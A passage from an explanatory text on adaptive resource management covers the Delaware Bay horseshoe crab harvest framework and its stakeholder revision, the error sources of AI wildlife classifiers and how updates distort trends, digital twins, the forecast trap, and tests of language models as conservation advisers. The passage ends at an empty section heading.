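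If the crab estimate is roughly right, the proposed harvest would have a modest effect. A catch of 175,000 is about 0.9 per cent of 19.38 million females. If 26 per cent die naturally each year and recruitment stays steady, taking that share every year would eventually leave about 2.5 per cent fewer females. The effect would be larger if fewer females meant fewer young crabs, or if the true population were much smaller. Doubts about the count and the habitat are therefore stronger reasons for caution than the size of the catch.

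### Putting stakeholders' values into the functions

Some years later, the reviewers' warning about values led to a formal attempt to revise the functions. The modelling subcommittee recommended hiring an independent expert in structured decision making, and ASMFC chose Compass Resource Management. Fourteen people took part, representing bait fishers, bait dealers, biomedical companies and three kinds of conservation group. They met online, then for two days in Ocean City, Maryland, in January 2026, and online again in April. This was the outer cycle of double-loop learning because it changed the objectives and not just the estimates.

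The facilitators asked everyone to argue both for and against a female harvest. For each number needed, participants answered separately online, looked at one another's answers, discussed the differences and could then revise their own.

Five fishers and dealers said they would trade a median of 2.65 males for one female, with answers ranging from about 2 to 3. The two biomedical representatives said 1, because both sexes yield the same amount of blood, but agreed that the function was about bait. The ratio in the framework will therefore rise from 2 to 2.65.

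By itself, this change favours harvesting females, which conservationists oppose. Under the assumptions in the table above, a catch of 500,000 males and no females now gives 54 per cent of the maximum crab utility. At the new ratio it would give 47 per cent, so adding females would increase utility by more than it does now.

Seven conservation representatives rated how satisfied they would be with different numbers of red knots in 2050, from none up to 152,900, the highest published estimate. The new red knot curve joins the medians of their answers. Unlike the old curve, it penalises a fall below today's numbers, and it rises more gradually above them. This gives the program a reason to protect existing birds and some credit for a partial recovery.

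Critics had pointed out that the harvest formulas could never produce a limit of zero, even if the crabs or the birds had almost disappeared. This is the weakness of choosing a formula's shape in advance. The participants preferred to fix the problem within the framework rather than have the board set a separate rule. The technical committees then proposed that the framework allow no female harvest when the estimated number of females is below 7 million, the median of the committee members' suggestions.

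Two participants first opposed it as too low because it would permit a decline of about 63 per cent before taking effect. They then accepted it as a temporary measure and asked for a process to consider a higher one.

The benchmarks the committees used include a predicted equilibrium of 7.8 million females with no bait harvest, which is well under half the 2024 population estimate. If that prediction is right, the stock will shrink a great deal even under the ban and settle just above the threshold, and ordinary variation would often push it below. If it is wrong, the simulations that produce the harvest formulas are probably too pessimistic about crabs. Managers should find out whether the prediction is right before they rely on the threshold.

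The maximum harvests remain at 500,000 males and 210,000 females because the group could not agree on a change. Fishers wanted room for the market to recover, and others would not discuss an increase while the public rejected the present limits. The reward function is also unchanged. Some participants wanted to add terms for habitat, other shorebirds or uncaught female crabs, or to give the red knots more weight. ASMFC staff and the technical experts answered that any new term must be measurable and predictable. The facilitators asked whether people would accept a female harvest if the framework still produced one with the new terms.

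The participants voted on four questions at the final meeting. "Accept" meant that they could live with the proposal and would support it outside the group:

| Proposal | Endorse | Accept | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the female harvest below a threshold of at least 7 million females, for now | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Use the new red knot curve | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Keep the reward function | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Use the framework's results even if they allow a female harvest | 3 | 5 | 3 |

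In the last row, three of eleven would still reject the result if it allowed a female harvest, although everyone who voted accepted the threshold and the new curve. None of the three gave a reason. Others had said during the talks that they distrusted the science. The process had deliberately excluded that subject. ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management in the Delaware Bay Region* (2026) lists the population models among the decisions out of scope. Separating values from facts let participants agree on the values, but it could not win over people whose objections were about facts. The participants asked for a working session on the egg data and an attempt to include habitat.

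### The board's response

The board heard the results on 5 May 2026. It passed no motion but told the modelling subcommittee to make the recommended changes and test the new functions against the existing model, according to ASMFC (2026). The higher value of a female favours a larger female harvest, while the new red knot curve probably favours a smaller one. The threshold matters only if the stock falls a long way. New simulations are needed to show the net effect.

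According to the agenda in ASMFC's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), the board was to see the revised model on 10 November 2026, review the limits for 2027 and consider starting an addendum to put the new functions into use. In May, ASMFC outlined a process that includes one to three months to draft such an addendum and 30 days of public comment before a final vote. The 2027 limits already exclude females, so the revised functions are unlikely to affect a harvest before 2028 unless the board reopens those limits.

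## AI in monitoring and forecasting

The Delaware Bay harvest formulas use estimates of crab and red knot numbers, and part of the dispute there is about whether those estimates are right. Any policy that assigns management options to states of the resource depends on its counts in the same way. Programs that recognise animals in photographs and sound recordings can supply counts sooner, and from more places, than people can alone. They also make mistakes, and improving a program can change the counts even when the number of animals has stayed the same.

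### From recordings to a count

A camera trap takes a picture when something moves in front of it, often a branch, so the usual first step is to set aside the empty pictures. MegaDetector, a widely used program, finds the pictures that contain an animal, and a person or a second program then identifies the species. With sound, a program converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of pitch over time, and looks for the shapes of known calls. Both methods produce a list of detections, each with a place, a time and a confidence score.

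A list of recorded calls doesn't give the number of animals, because one bat circling a microphone can leave as many calls as fifty bats that pass once. Hoggatt, Starbuck and O'Keefe (2024), in *Acoustic monitoring yields informative bat population density estimates*, addressed this problem for the endangered Indiana bat at 51 sites in Missouri. They put the number of calls, the angles over which a microphone picks them up and the weather into a random encounter model, which estimates how many animals there must be for the detector to record that many calls. It takes less work to use an index, a number that should rise and fall with the population although nobody knows the ratio between the two. An index is good enough for comparing years as long as that ratio stays the same.

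### Missed animals, false detections and new sites

Recall is the share of real calls or animals that the program detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Users trade one against the other by choosing the lowest confidence score to accept. Raising this threshold removes false detections along with some real ones.

For common species both errors can be small. The British Trust for Ornithology reports a true positive rate of 93 to 100 per cent for its own classifiers, after people checked more than 86,000 recordings of European bats. *Distribution of common pipistrelle (Pipistrellus pipistrellus) activity is altered by airflow disruption*, a study of bats near wind turbines, reports the same results whether the analysis accepted identifications with up to a 50 per cent risk of error or only up to 10 per cent.

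Rare species are much harder to track. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 recordings contain a rare bat, and that the program detects it in 90 per cent of those but also wrongly identifies it in 1 per cent of the others. It will report 18 real detections and about 100 false ones. If the bat then declines until only 5 recordings contain it, the total will drop from about 118 to about 104, so a decline of three-quarters will look like a decline of about one-ninth.

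This is a practical problem in the United States, where a fungal disease has made several once-common bat species so scarce that surveyors struggle to catch them and rely more on recordings. *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species* reports that programs for identifying bats from their calls are not equally accurate for species in that region.

The third source of error is an unfamiliar site. A program may do well on the forest where its training pictures came from and badly on a grassland with different light, plants and animals. *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (2024) found that the quality and quantity of the training data affect the ecological measures that researchers calculate from the labels. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, advise developers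 to re-test a program in each new setting. They also want the people who will use the results to help set the acceptable error rates beforehand, because the two errors have different consequences. A false record of a rare bat might delay a building project, and a missed one might lead to the loss of the bat's roost.

### How a better classifier creates a trend

Suppose bats at a group of sites make 100 calls during each year's survey. The classifier detects 60 per cent of them in the first year, and an update installed before the second survey raises the detection rate to 80 per cent.

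| | Real calls | Share detected | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, old classifier | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Year 2, updated classifier, no change in bats | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Year 2, updated classifier, a quarter fewer calls | 75 | 80% | 60 |

In the second row, an unchanged population appears to have grown by a third, and in the third row, a real decline is hidden. The update improves the estimates for the second year, but it distorts the comparison between years, which adaptive management depends on.

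A policy based on these counts would carry the error into the decision. If crews counted mallards this way, they would record a population of 4.5 million as 6 million after the update. With 5 million ponds, the 2025 duck table prescribes a restrictive season for 4.5 million mallards and a liberal one for 6 million. The false growth could also favour the wrong system model, as with the trout lake's switch to a sonar count.

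New microphones, a noisy road or a change in where staff place the cameras can also shift recall, usually with less warning than a software change.

### Checking, re-running and modelling the errors

The simplest way to correct for a classifier's errors is for an expert to check a sample of its results. Suppose a classifier labels 5,000 recordings as containing a species and leaves 20,000 unlabelled, and the expert listens to 200 chosen at random from each group. If 180 of the labelled recordings contain the species, about 4,500 of the 5,000 probably do. If 4 of the unlabelled recordings contain it, the classifier probably missed about 400. The estimated total is then 4,900 recordings with the species, and the classifier's recall, the share of these it found, is about 92 per cent.

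The estimate of misses is imprecise, because 4 in 200 is compatible with anything from about 100 to 1,000 missed recordings. Still, it is more useful than a check of only the labelled recordings, which can't reveal any misses. In the bat study *Solar fields in farmlands, their impact on bat presence and activity*, researchers checked 1 per cent of the files that the software had assigned to each species, and people went through the recordings that it could not identify. Staff have to repeat such checks after every software update and at every new kind of site.

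Re-running the old recordings through the new classifier is better for trends because it puts every year on the same scale. In the example, the updated version would also find 80 calls in the first year's recordings, and the apparent growth would disappear. This only works if somebody kept the recordings. *A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data* (Ovaskainen, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish phone app that sends raw audio to a central system so that later classifiers can reanalyse it. Users don't need to be able to identify birds, and the app produced 15 million bird detections over two years. James Cook University's *Acoustic observatory tracks threatened species* (2026) recommends keeping annotated recordings open to everyone so that researchers and managers can refine the classifiers.

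Statistical models can estimate how often a species is missed from the pattern of detections. An occupancy model needs several visits to each site, or several nights of recording. Suppose a species lives at 80 of 100 sites and the recorder has an even chance of detecting it on any night. Over three nights it will go undetected at an eighth of the occupied sites, so only 70 sites will have a detection. The analyst doesn't know the true number, but can estimate the nightly chance of detection from how often a site with a detection on one night has none on another. Dividing 70 by seven-eighths, the chance of at least one detection in three nights, gives 80.

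The basic version of this model treats every detection as real. If a species lives at only 5 of 100 sites, and the program has a 5 per cent chance per night of a false detection at each of the other 95, about 14 empty sites will appear occupied after three nights. More elaborate models allow for false detections, but they usually need some records that a person has verified. Surveyors can also use a maximum likelihood estimator to judge from a classifier's known error rates whether a species is present at a site. *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species* (2025) is a critique of this method.

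### Bats, rangers and inland fisheries

In the British Bat Survey, as Ammar and colleagues describe it, volunteers set out sound recorders, a program called BatDetect2 identifies the bats, and ecologists review uncertain calls, especially those of rare or hard-to-identify species. The Bat Conservation Trust turns the results into national population trends, which inform the UK's biodiversity indicators and its assessments of conservation status.

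The verified calls also go back into training the classifier. This is sensible, but as in the worked example, each round of training can change the share of calls the program detects. The trend is still reliable if staff re-run old recordings through each new version or measure its recall. The case study gives no error rates and doesn't mention re-running. According to the study, the survey stores audio selectively to keep costs down, which limits how much could be re-run.

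In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia, rangers use camera traps to learn how land management affects animals of cultural and conservation concern. The AI model MegaDetector reduced the pictures they had to examine from 925,088 to 172,290 and shortened the processing from six months to two, according to Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026). Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026) called this an 81.4 per cent cut in image-processing workload. However, the average time spent on data processing fell by only about a fifth, from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight.

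People still verify the results, and the rangers put more effort into identifying species. They also spent some of the time saved on recording local languages, making newsletters and videos, and running workshops. One of the programme's purposes is to provide work for Traditional Owners and rangers, and full automation would partly defeat it. The published figures don't include the number of animals in the roughly 750,000 pictures that the software set aside. If one picture in 200 contained an animal, the rangers lost nearly 3,800 records. Checking a few thousand of the pictures would be enough to estimate the number.

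Researchers at Washington State University and Google ran a fully automated system on hundreds of thousands to millions of wildlife pictures from places including Washington state and Glacier National Park. *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (Washington State Magazine, 2026) reports that the analysis took days, where human review can take months or even a year, and led to nearly the same scientific conclusions. Comparing conclusions is a better test than comparing labels, because a program can mislabel many pictures without changing the map of where a species lives. *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (The Applied Ecologist, 2026) notes that people still often check the labels before analysis.

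Work on inland fisheries is at a much earlier stage. *Using AI to GO FISH*, from the US ecological synthesis centre NCEAS, describes a group of 18 experts from 10 countries who first met in person in June 2026. They are writing shared standards for data that are in incompatible forms or, for many of the most important fisheries, don't exist. Satellites help, but their data have to be checked against field measurements, which are expensive. The group wants to find out which field measurements managers can't do without, a value-of-information question that recognition software can't answer by itself.

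### When faster data help

Some decisions can use a result within hours. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* reports a trial of cameras that recognise people and tigers and send the pictures immediately. One camera at an Indian reserve photographed the same gang of poachers on two nights, and officials identified them from the pictures. This is more an alarm system than adaptive management, because nobody was testing a prediction.

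Pest control comes closer to the adaptive management cycle. On Cape York in Queensland, feral pigs dig up turtle nests. The NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *Using artificial intelligence to protect baby turtles from feral pigs* notes that control has cut nest losses by up to 90 per cent, but that floods and impassable tracks make it hard to see whether a given effort is working. Rangers who found out within days whether control was working could move to another beach in the same nesting season, and so complete several cycles a year. More generally, *Man versus machine* points out that camera programmes often classify a picture weeks or months after it was taken, which can cause significant costs and delays.

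Faster processing of monitoring data helps a yearly decision only if the results would otherwise arrive after the deadline. The duck managers already have the spring count months before they decide in October, so getting it within days would not help. For the trout lake, any result that arrives before the season opens is early enough. Cutting processing from six months to two helps if the managers decide three months after the survey, but not if they decide nine months after it.

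Yearly programmes may gain more from the lower cost. Money saved on labelling can pay for more recorders, which makes the count more precise and so changes the model weights sooner.

### Digital twins and the Dangermond Preserve

A digital twin is a computer representation of a real place that sensors keep up to date. Stricter definitions also require the model to influence what people do there. Artioli, Borga and Costa (2026), in *Environmental Digital Twins*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found none that had reached demonstration in an operational environment. That probably understates what exists, since *GAEA* (2025) describes a twin of Cyprus that had been running for three years, with 27 services for many kinds of users, and the Finnish bird app feeds another.

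The best-documented case in conservation is the Jack and Laura Dangermond Preserve, 24,000 acres on the California coast owned by The Nature Conservancy. *A Digital Twin of the Dangermond Preserve Fosters Open Science* (Easterday and Reynolds, 2024) describes a network of weather stations, stream gauges, wildlife cameras and 27 groundwater sensors, and a digital twin still in development. *Inside The Dangermond Preserve, Nature's Digital Twin* (Geo Week News) later reported more than 100 sensors, with 41 wells sending readings every 15 minutes. Two staff run the system.

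Staff at the site use the system to make decisions. Steelhead, a sea-going trout, died out in the main watershed in the 1990s. Staff modelled high and low flows and concluded that there was viable habitat. Two dams were then removed, opening more than 13 miles of that habitat. Managers also use the system to choose which of about 30 stream barriers to remove first, plan controlled burns and decide on cattle movements.

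The rest is still a plan. According to the preserve's page, *Advance Applied Research and Conservation Technology*, staff "continue to build" the twin, which the page defines as an open data repository and its supporting infrastructure. Wright (2026), in *Conservation-focused digital twins*, sets out stages of maturity from basic data collection to management with AI, and calls the field "still emerging". The wider ambition is to extend the approach across the Conservancy's roughly 5 million acres in California and perhaps to field stations around the world.

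These accounts come from people with a stake in the project. The preserve is named after the founders of Esri, who gave $165 million for it. Esri's software runs the data hub, and Wright works for the company.

None of them reports comparing a prediction with what the sensors later measured, which is the step that would make the twin adaptive. The stream barriers would be a good place to start. Removing them one at a time is a repeated decision, so staff could record the flow and the number of fish they expect after each removal and correct the model before choosing the next barrier.

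### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

More data do not guarantee a model that can predict the effect of management. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, using laboratory cultures that should be far easier to predict than any reserve. They used daily counts of three to five species of single-celled animals in 110 cultures, and found 500 versions of a standard set of equations that fitted each culture about equally well. With the first 18 days as data, none of the best 50 versions could predict the 19th day to within 25 per cent for every species. The forecasts were worse than assuming no change. When one species was suppressed in simulations, the versions gave no clear answer in 91 per cent of cases about whether another would gain or lose.

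The study used one family of equations and fewer than 20 counts per species. A programme with decades of varied management would have more data, but according to the study, real ecosystems are harder in every other respect.

Even a model that forecasts well can be a poor guide, as the ecologist Carl Boettiger argues in *The Forecast Trap*. Suppose managers want the largest steady catch. The best policy is then constant escapement, with the stock left at the size where it grows fastest. Here are two models of an invented stock:

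| Fish left after the season | Real growth by next season | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 932 | 466 | **1,000** |
| 5,000 | **1,000** | **500** | 942 |
| 6,000 | 960 | 480 | 833 |

Managers who trust model 1 leave 5,000 fish and expect to catch 500, but they catch 1,000. Their catch is the best possible, although their forecast is badly wrong every year. Managers who trust model 2 leave 3,700 fish, expect to catch 1,000 and catch 932. Their forecast is nearly right, so they have little reason to suspect that leaving more fish would increase their catch. Updating by Bayes' rule would soon give model 2 more weight than model 1.

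The loss in this example is small, about 7 per cent of the catch, but the losses in Boettiger's examples are larger. In one simulation, managers balance catches of herring and striped bass against the conservation of cormorants, which also eat the herring. Managers using a model that forecast bass and cormorants accurately achieved 38 per cent of the attainable score, and would have seen the stocks fall as it predicted. With a model whose forecasts were much worse, they came close to 100 per cent.

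According to *The Forecast Trap*, the trap can occur only when some wrong models also recommend the right policy and the true model is missing from the set. Both conditions are common in ecology, though Boettiger grants that a few simulations can't show how often managers fall into the trap. In the simulations where updating the weights lowered the catch, managers started with 99 per cent of the weight on the model that happened to give the best policy. Real managers would have no way to know which model to favour.

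Learning is still worthwhile, but forecast accuracy alone is a poor basis for it. Boettiger suggests considering a wider set of models and choosing policies that do tolerably under all of them over the best policy under one. Managers can also try an option that none of the models recommends. In the example, leaving 5,000 fish for a few years would show that model 2 underestimates growth at that stock size, and the catch would rise. But the fishermen would have to give up about 1,300 fish in the first season, with only a suspicion to justify it.

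## Language models as advisers in planning and review

Agencies need staff time to write the wider set of system models that Boettiger advises considering, find out what other programmes have tried, draft the plan and explain it to the people it affects. Many are short of staff for all of this. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can now do part of each job. Researchers have tested how well these programs find evidence and build system models, but have barely tested whether managers who consult them make better decisions.

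### What ocean professionals use AI for

For OCTO's *The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Ocean Conservation and Management* (2026), 190 ocean professionals answered questions about AI of all kinds between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 55 per cent already used it, 33 per cent were interested or planned to, and 12 per cent wanted nothing to do with it. OCTO sent the survey to four mailing lists, the largest with 20,000 members, so fewer than 1 per cent replied, and people with strong views on AI were probably the likeliest to. The 55 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for the whole profession. The gap between what respondents do and what they would like to do is more informative:

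| Use of AI | Do it now | Would like to |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 37% | 11% |
| Literature review and research | 32% | 7% |
| Summarising documents | 22% | 5% |
| Brainstorming and developing frameworks | 13% | 4% |
| Identifying and monitoring species | 22% | 34% |
| Modelling, forecasting and decision support | 6% | 21% |

Ocean experts who answered a survey mostly used AI to save time on text, and wanted it to help with analysis. One researcher hoped for results on "management-relevant timescales", and others hoped for better monitoring in regions with little data. Many who rejected AI distrusted its results or worried about its environmental impact. Interest that people had not yet acted on seemed greatest in Africa, Asia and Latin America, though only eight respondents worked in Africa. Intertidal Agency described the survey in its newsletter as possibly the first of its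 kind for ocean experts.

### Finding and summarising evidence

Conservation Evidence, a database run from the University of Cambridge, summarises studies of whether particular actions help wildlife. For *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) had a language model write multiple-choice questions from these summaries, and two reviewers picked 45 clear ones. Six members of the database's team answered the questions with the database open. Ten language models answered the same questions after a search program gave the models two documents from the database.

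The experts averaged 94.8 per cent and took a median of 140 seconds per question. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each got 44 of the 45 right (97.8 per cent). Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did significantly worse than the experts. One question is worth more than two percentage points here, so the test can't separate good models from very good ones. Iyer and colleagues also ran the models on 1,867 questions that nobody had checked by hand, which makes it easier to see how much the search program contributes:

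| What the model received | GPT-4o (best) | Llama 3.1 8B (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it answered from memory | 70% | 63% |
| Two documents found by keyword | 83% | 74% |
| Two documents found by similar meaning | 86% | 78% |
| Two documents found both ways, then re-ranked | 90% | 80% |
| The right document | 95% | 90% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly from memory, 90 per cent with the best search and 95 per cent when given the right document. About half the errors made with the best search therefore came from the search itself, so an agency that sets up such a tool should test the search separately. Iyer and colleagues expect general chatbots without this kind of design to perform poorly and misinform decision-makers.

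The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. However, the ecological research surveyed in *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) still mostly used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on questions answered from memory are also hard to interpret, because the database is free online and the models may have been trained on it. Ammar and colleagues recommend testing models on material that appeared after their training ended.

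The exam covered only the 2,250 actions that at least one study has tested. It left out the harder case of untested actions, which make up about four in ten of the 3,890 in the database. A manager who asks about one of these needs to be told that there is no evidence, and the exam did not check whether a model would give that answer. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model's summaries overstate the evidence, for example by presenting two small studies as conclusive. The University of Cambridge team planning *Conservation Co-pilot*, a chat interface to the same database, names faithful representation of the evidence as its main challenge.

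Language models working from memory alone are weakest on details that matter for decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on 21,955 species from the Red List, the international register of extinction risk. Without web search, the models placed species in the right biological groups 94.9 per cent of the time but gave the right conservation status only 27.2 per cent of the time. Always answering with the most common conservation category would have scored 32.2 per cent, and GPT-4.1, the best of the five, scored 42.8 per cent.

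Uryu concludes that language models can retrieve information but can't reason about conservation, and attributes this to their architecture. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A species' status depends on figures such as how fast its population is falling, and the models weren't given these, so they could only recall or guess the status. The study also left out models designed for reasoning and didn't compare the models with people. It does show that a manager shouldn't ask a chatbot for a species' status without giving it access to the Red List.

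### Rival explanations and population models

Managers can use Bayes' rule to weigh only the explanations that someone has written down. A language model asked why the trout count fell to 7,000 could quickly suggest disease, a cold spring, unreported catches or a new predator. Testing these suggestions takes more work, because each needs its own prediction and usually its own measurement.

Uryu's threat test comes closest to this job. The models had to choose which of 12 kinds of threat each species faces, and on average they named 1.7 per species that the Red List doesn't. According to Uryu, they tended to add generic threats and miss specific ones. The size of the problem is unclear because the published scores conflict. Uryu reports that 90 per cent of the answers contained at least one correct threat, but that only 4 per cent of the threats named were correct. If 90 per cent of answers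 contained a correct threat and the average answer had 1.7 false ones, more than 30 per cent of the threats named would have to be correct.

*AI-Driven Knowledge Synthesis for Food Web Parameterisation* presents SPELL, a program that uses a language model to sort marine species into groups and draft a table of what eats what. Its results agreed with experts 81.6 per cent of the time, but it did less well with seabed animals, parasites and species whose diets vary. Only 51 to 59 per cent of the feeding links were highly stable across repeated runs. Modellers could build rival system models that differ on the unstable links. The stable links still need checking, since a program can make the same mistake every time.

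Other researchers have used language models to write whole system models. In AIME, the program described in *Data-Driven Discovery of Mechanistic Ecosystem Models with LLMs*, a language model proposes equations, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies the versions that fit the data best. On a standard plankton model with known equations, AIME recovered the dynamics almost perfectly. For outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, its best models came close to those of human experts.

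Language models that can run programs and act on the results, called agents, do much better than models that only write. *MorpheusAI* (2026) covers 15 studies of living tissue, a different subject from resource management but one that involves the same steps of turning a hypothesis into equations and checking the output. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.55 when it could only write the simulation and 0.83 to 0.86 when it could also run it. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.11 when it could only write the simulation and 0.60 to 0.73 when it could also run it. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores had agreed closely with those of human experts in an earlier round.

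In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), twelve agents built models of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, from 35 years of observations. Six of the final models beat a published one on the overall score. The best, by Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.515, against 0.378 for the published model. The published model was the best at reproducing the observed statistics, but most of the agents' models did better on prediction and on the underlying dynamics. Some agents, including Claude Opus 5, ended with a model that scored lower than one they had saved earlier, so it would be unwise to accept an agent's last version without comparing it with earlier ones.

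Such tools could help people who have no access to a modeller. In *An AI-Supported Platform for Marine Ecosystem Modelling*, Spillias (2026) argues that marine ecosystem modelling depends on a small pool of specialists, and that the people who know a local system best often can't reach them. His answer is a desktop platform supported by AI.

Adaptive management needs more than one model that fits the record well. If the trout lake had been closed for thirty years, the club's model and the biologists' model would both fit the counts, and an agent that looked only for a good fit could stop after writing either one. Managers should ask the agent for several models that fit the record equally well but whose predictions for the management options differ as much as possible. An agent can write and run dozens of candidates, so finding such models may be the most valuable modelling job to give it,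 but the published tests mostly score the quality of a single model.

### Drafting plans and environmental reviews

US agencies have begun to use AI in the environmental reviews that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires before many federal projects. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes a 2025 order by the Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum. According to the order, AI has already produced results including "streamlined environmental reviews". The order also requires a person to oversee the AI's work. The Department of Energy, the Air Force and the state of Minnesota have also invested in tools to speed up reviews or permits. The briefing gives no error rates and no figures for time saved, so it does not show whether the reviews have improved or only become faster. It also mentions that agencies are cutting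 staff. Those cuts make AI more attractive but leave fewer people to check its work.

The Department of the Interior (2026) has since issued a policy on generative AI that allows staff to use sensitive data only in approved tools. Users are responsible for identifying sensitive data by checking a document's markings or asking. For example, a biologist with an unmarked spreadsheet of eagle nest locations would have to think to ask whether it is sensitive.

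Lawyers worry about how the use of AI affects the record behind a decision. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. Beveridge & Diamond expects opponents of a project to raise concerns about AI in lawsuits even when the documents contain no errors. Staff will also struggle to explain a decision to a judge if they didn't do the reasoning themselves.

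Slides from a 2026 conference of NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, list as acceptable uses of AI formatting, exploring data and summarising large datasets if a person reviews the result. They advise against using it to draft full sections of a review, produce generic impact analysis or reach conclusions. Under their rule, practitioners use only output that they can explain, check against independent sources and defend in a public record. This professional advice isn't based on a trial, but the rule is easy to apply.

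Checking a draft plan may suit a language model better than writing one. Courts have rejected adaptive plans with vague promises, so an agency could ask a model to list every commitment in the draft that has no threshold, deadline or named action. A lawyer can then check each item in a minute. The model might miss some, but the agency would still be better off than with no check at all.

### Explaining a model to the public

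Some people on Delaware Bay saw the crab harvest framework as a black box even though its formulas fit on a chart. A chat interface could let a fisherman ask what the limit would be if the number of female crabs fell by half. The program has to run the real formula, because if it makes up a plausible number from old reports, it will mislead him in a way he can't detect. *Fast‐tracking ecological interpretation using bespoke quantitative large language models* (2025) takes a step in this direction by letting people query ecological and climate datasets in plain language.

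Translation is a simpler use of language models. One respondent to OCTO's survey, whose main language isn't English, uses AI to translate and write reports. Agencies could use AI to translate a proposed harvest rule into the languages local fishermen read, and have a speaker of each language check the thresholds.

Users can also trust an explanation too much. The University of Rhode Island's *Leveraging Technological Equity* describes a team that built an experimental chatbot on the UN treaty for marine life in the high seas, to study how language models might influence negotiations. The publication warns of automation bias, in which people defer to an AI system over more reputable sources, and of confirmation bias, in which they favour answers that match what they already believe. An angler who is sure that food supply limits the trout population may ask a chatbot for arguments against the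 biologists, get some good ones and come to the meeting more certain.

### Gaps in coverage

Language models are most accurate about the species and places that people have written most about. In Uryu's test, the five models gave the right status for 50.8 per cent of mammals, 33.5 per cent of amphibians and 19.3 per cent of plants. They scored 53.5 per cent on where vertebrates live and 16.7 per cent for fungi. The models in Iyer and colleagues' test did worst on reptiles, freshwater invasive species, and butterflies and moths. Uryu cites a finding that non-English sources make up 65 per cent of the references in national biodiversity assessments, although international reviews largely ignore them.

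Ammar and colleagues add that performance varies across languages and regions, and that AI-generated text may contaminate the evidence that later reviews rely on. They also warn of persuasive summaries that hide uncertainty and make it unclear who is accountable. A reader can't tell from fluent prose whether a claim rests on thirty studies or one. OCTO's respondents in Africa, Asia and Latin America seemed the most eager to start using AI, and many of them have little published research to draw on.

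Agencies can give the model their own survey reports and local studies to search, as SPELL does with unstructured local knowledge. *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* argues for small open models that a laboratory adapts and runs on its own computers. These models can process documents whose licences forbid uploading them to outside servers, and nobody else can change the models without notice. Agencies can also require every summary to list the number of studies, where they took place and how large they were. This would expose thin evidence if somebody checks the list.

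### The same advice everywhere

Suppose the managers of ten similar lakes ask a language model how to rebuild their trout populations, and it advises each of them to stock young fish. They all do so in the same year, the next spring is wet, and trout increase in every lake. With no unstocked lakes for comparison, nobody can tell whether the stocking or the weather caused the increase.

This hazard has been argued for but not yet measured, but Uryu's results suggest that using models from different companies might not remove it. All five models listed countries where a species doesn't live, added false threats and did better on vertebrates than on invertebrates. Managers already copy one another and keep to usual practices, so language models may not make advice much more uniform than it is now. A shared adviser could even help by proposing a different option for each lake so that the managers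 can compare them. But a model that answers one manager at a time won't do this unless an organization that covers all ten lakes asks for it.

### Predictions that nobody writes down

If the trout lake's managers had not written down any predictions, and had asked a language model to explain the count of 7,000 when it arrived, the model would have produced a sensible explanation. It would have explained 6,000 or 9,000 equally well. No count could have shown such an explanation to be wrong, so the managers would have had nothing to correct the next year. Ammar and colleagues call the broader habit of letting a tool do the thinking "cognitive off-loading."

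Each manager writes a prediction before consulting the language model, then asks for the model's own prediction and records both with the date. This takes a few minutes. Managers can then use Bayes' rule to weight the language model's forecasts against those of the system models, and after several surveys they know how far to trust it. This works only if the language model stays the same, because an updated version is in effect a new forecaster. Running the model on the agency's own computers avoids that problem.

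### Dividing the work between people and tools

McCrea (2026) and 27 co-authors set out the Research-to-Decision (RED) framework in the preprint *Aligning evidence and action*. They start from the friction between scientists and policymakers, who have different timetables and different needs around uncertainty and accountability. The framework sorts the steps of ecological research into those that experts should lead, those that AI can speed up and those that need both. They also call for investment in technology, communication and infrastructure, and for "bridge scientists" to connect research with policy.

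In adaptive management, experts and the people affected would lead on objectives and on the predictions that managers write first. AI could speed up the search for evidence, and developing rival system models would need both people and AI. The bridge scientist resembles the permanent decision analyst whom Johnson and Pine want agencies to employ, and an agency that can't fund an analyst probably can't fund a bridge scientist either.

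RED and most of the practices above are proposals. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Large Language Models Show Promise for Ecological Research* (2026) reports that a review in *Conservation Biology* also calls for careful use and regulation of language models. Agencies could test some of these practices cheaply. On twenty similar lakes, each with its own manager, ten managers could write their predictions before consulting a language model and ten could consult it first. After a few seasons, the agency could see which group's predictions better matched the counts, and whether the managers who consulted the model first had all begun to predict the same thing.

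## How decision tools can distort the feedback, and what guards against it

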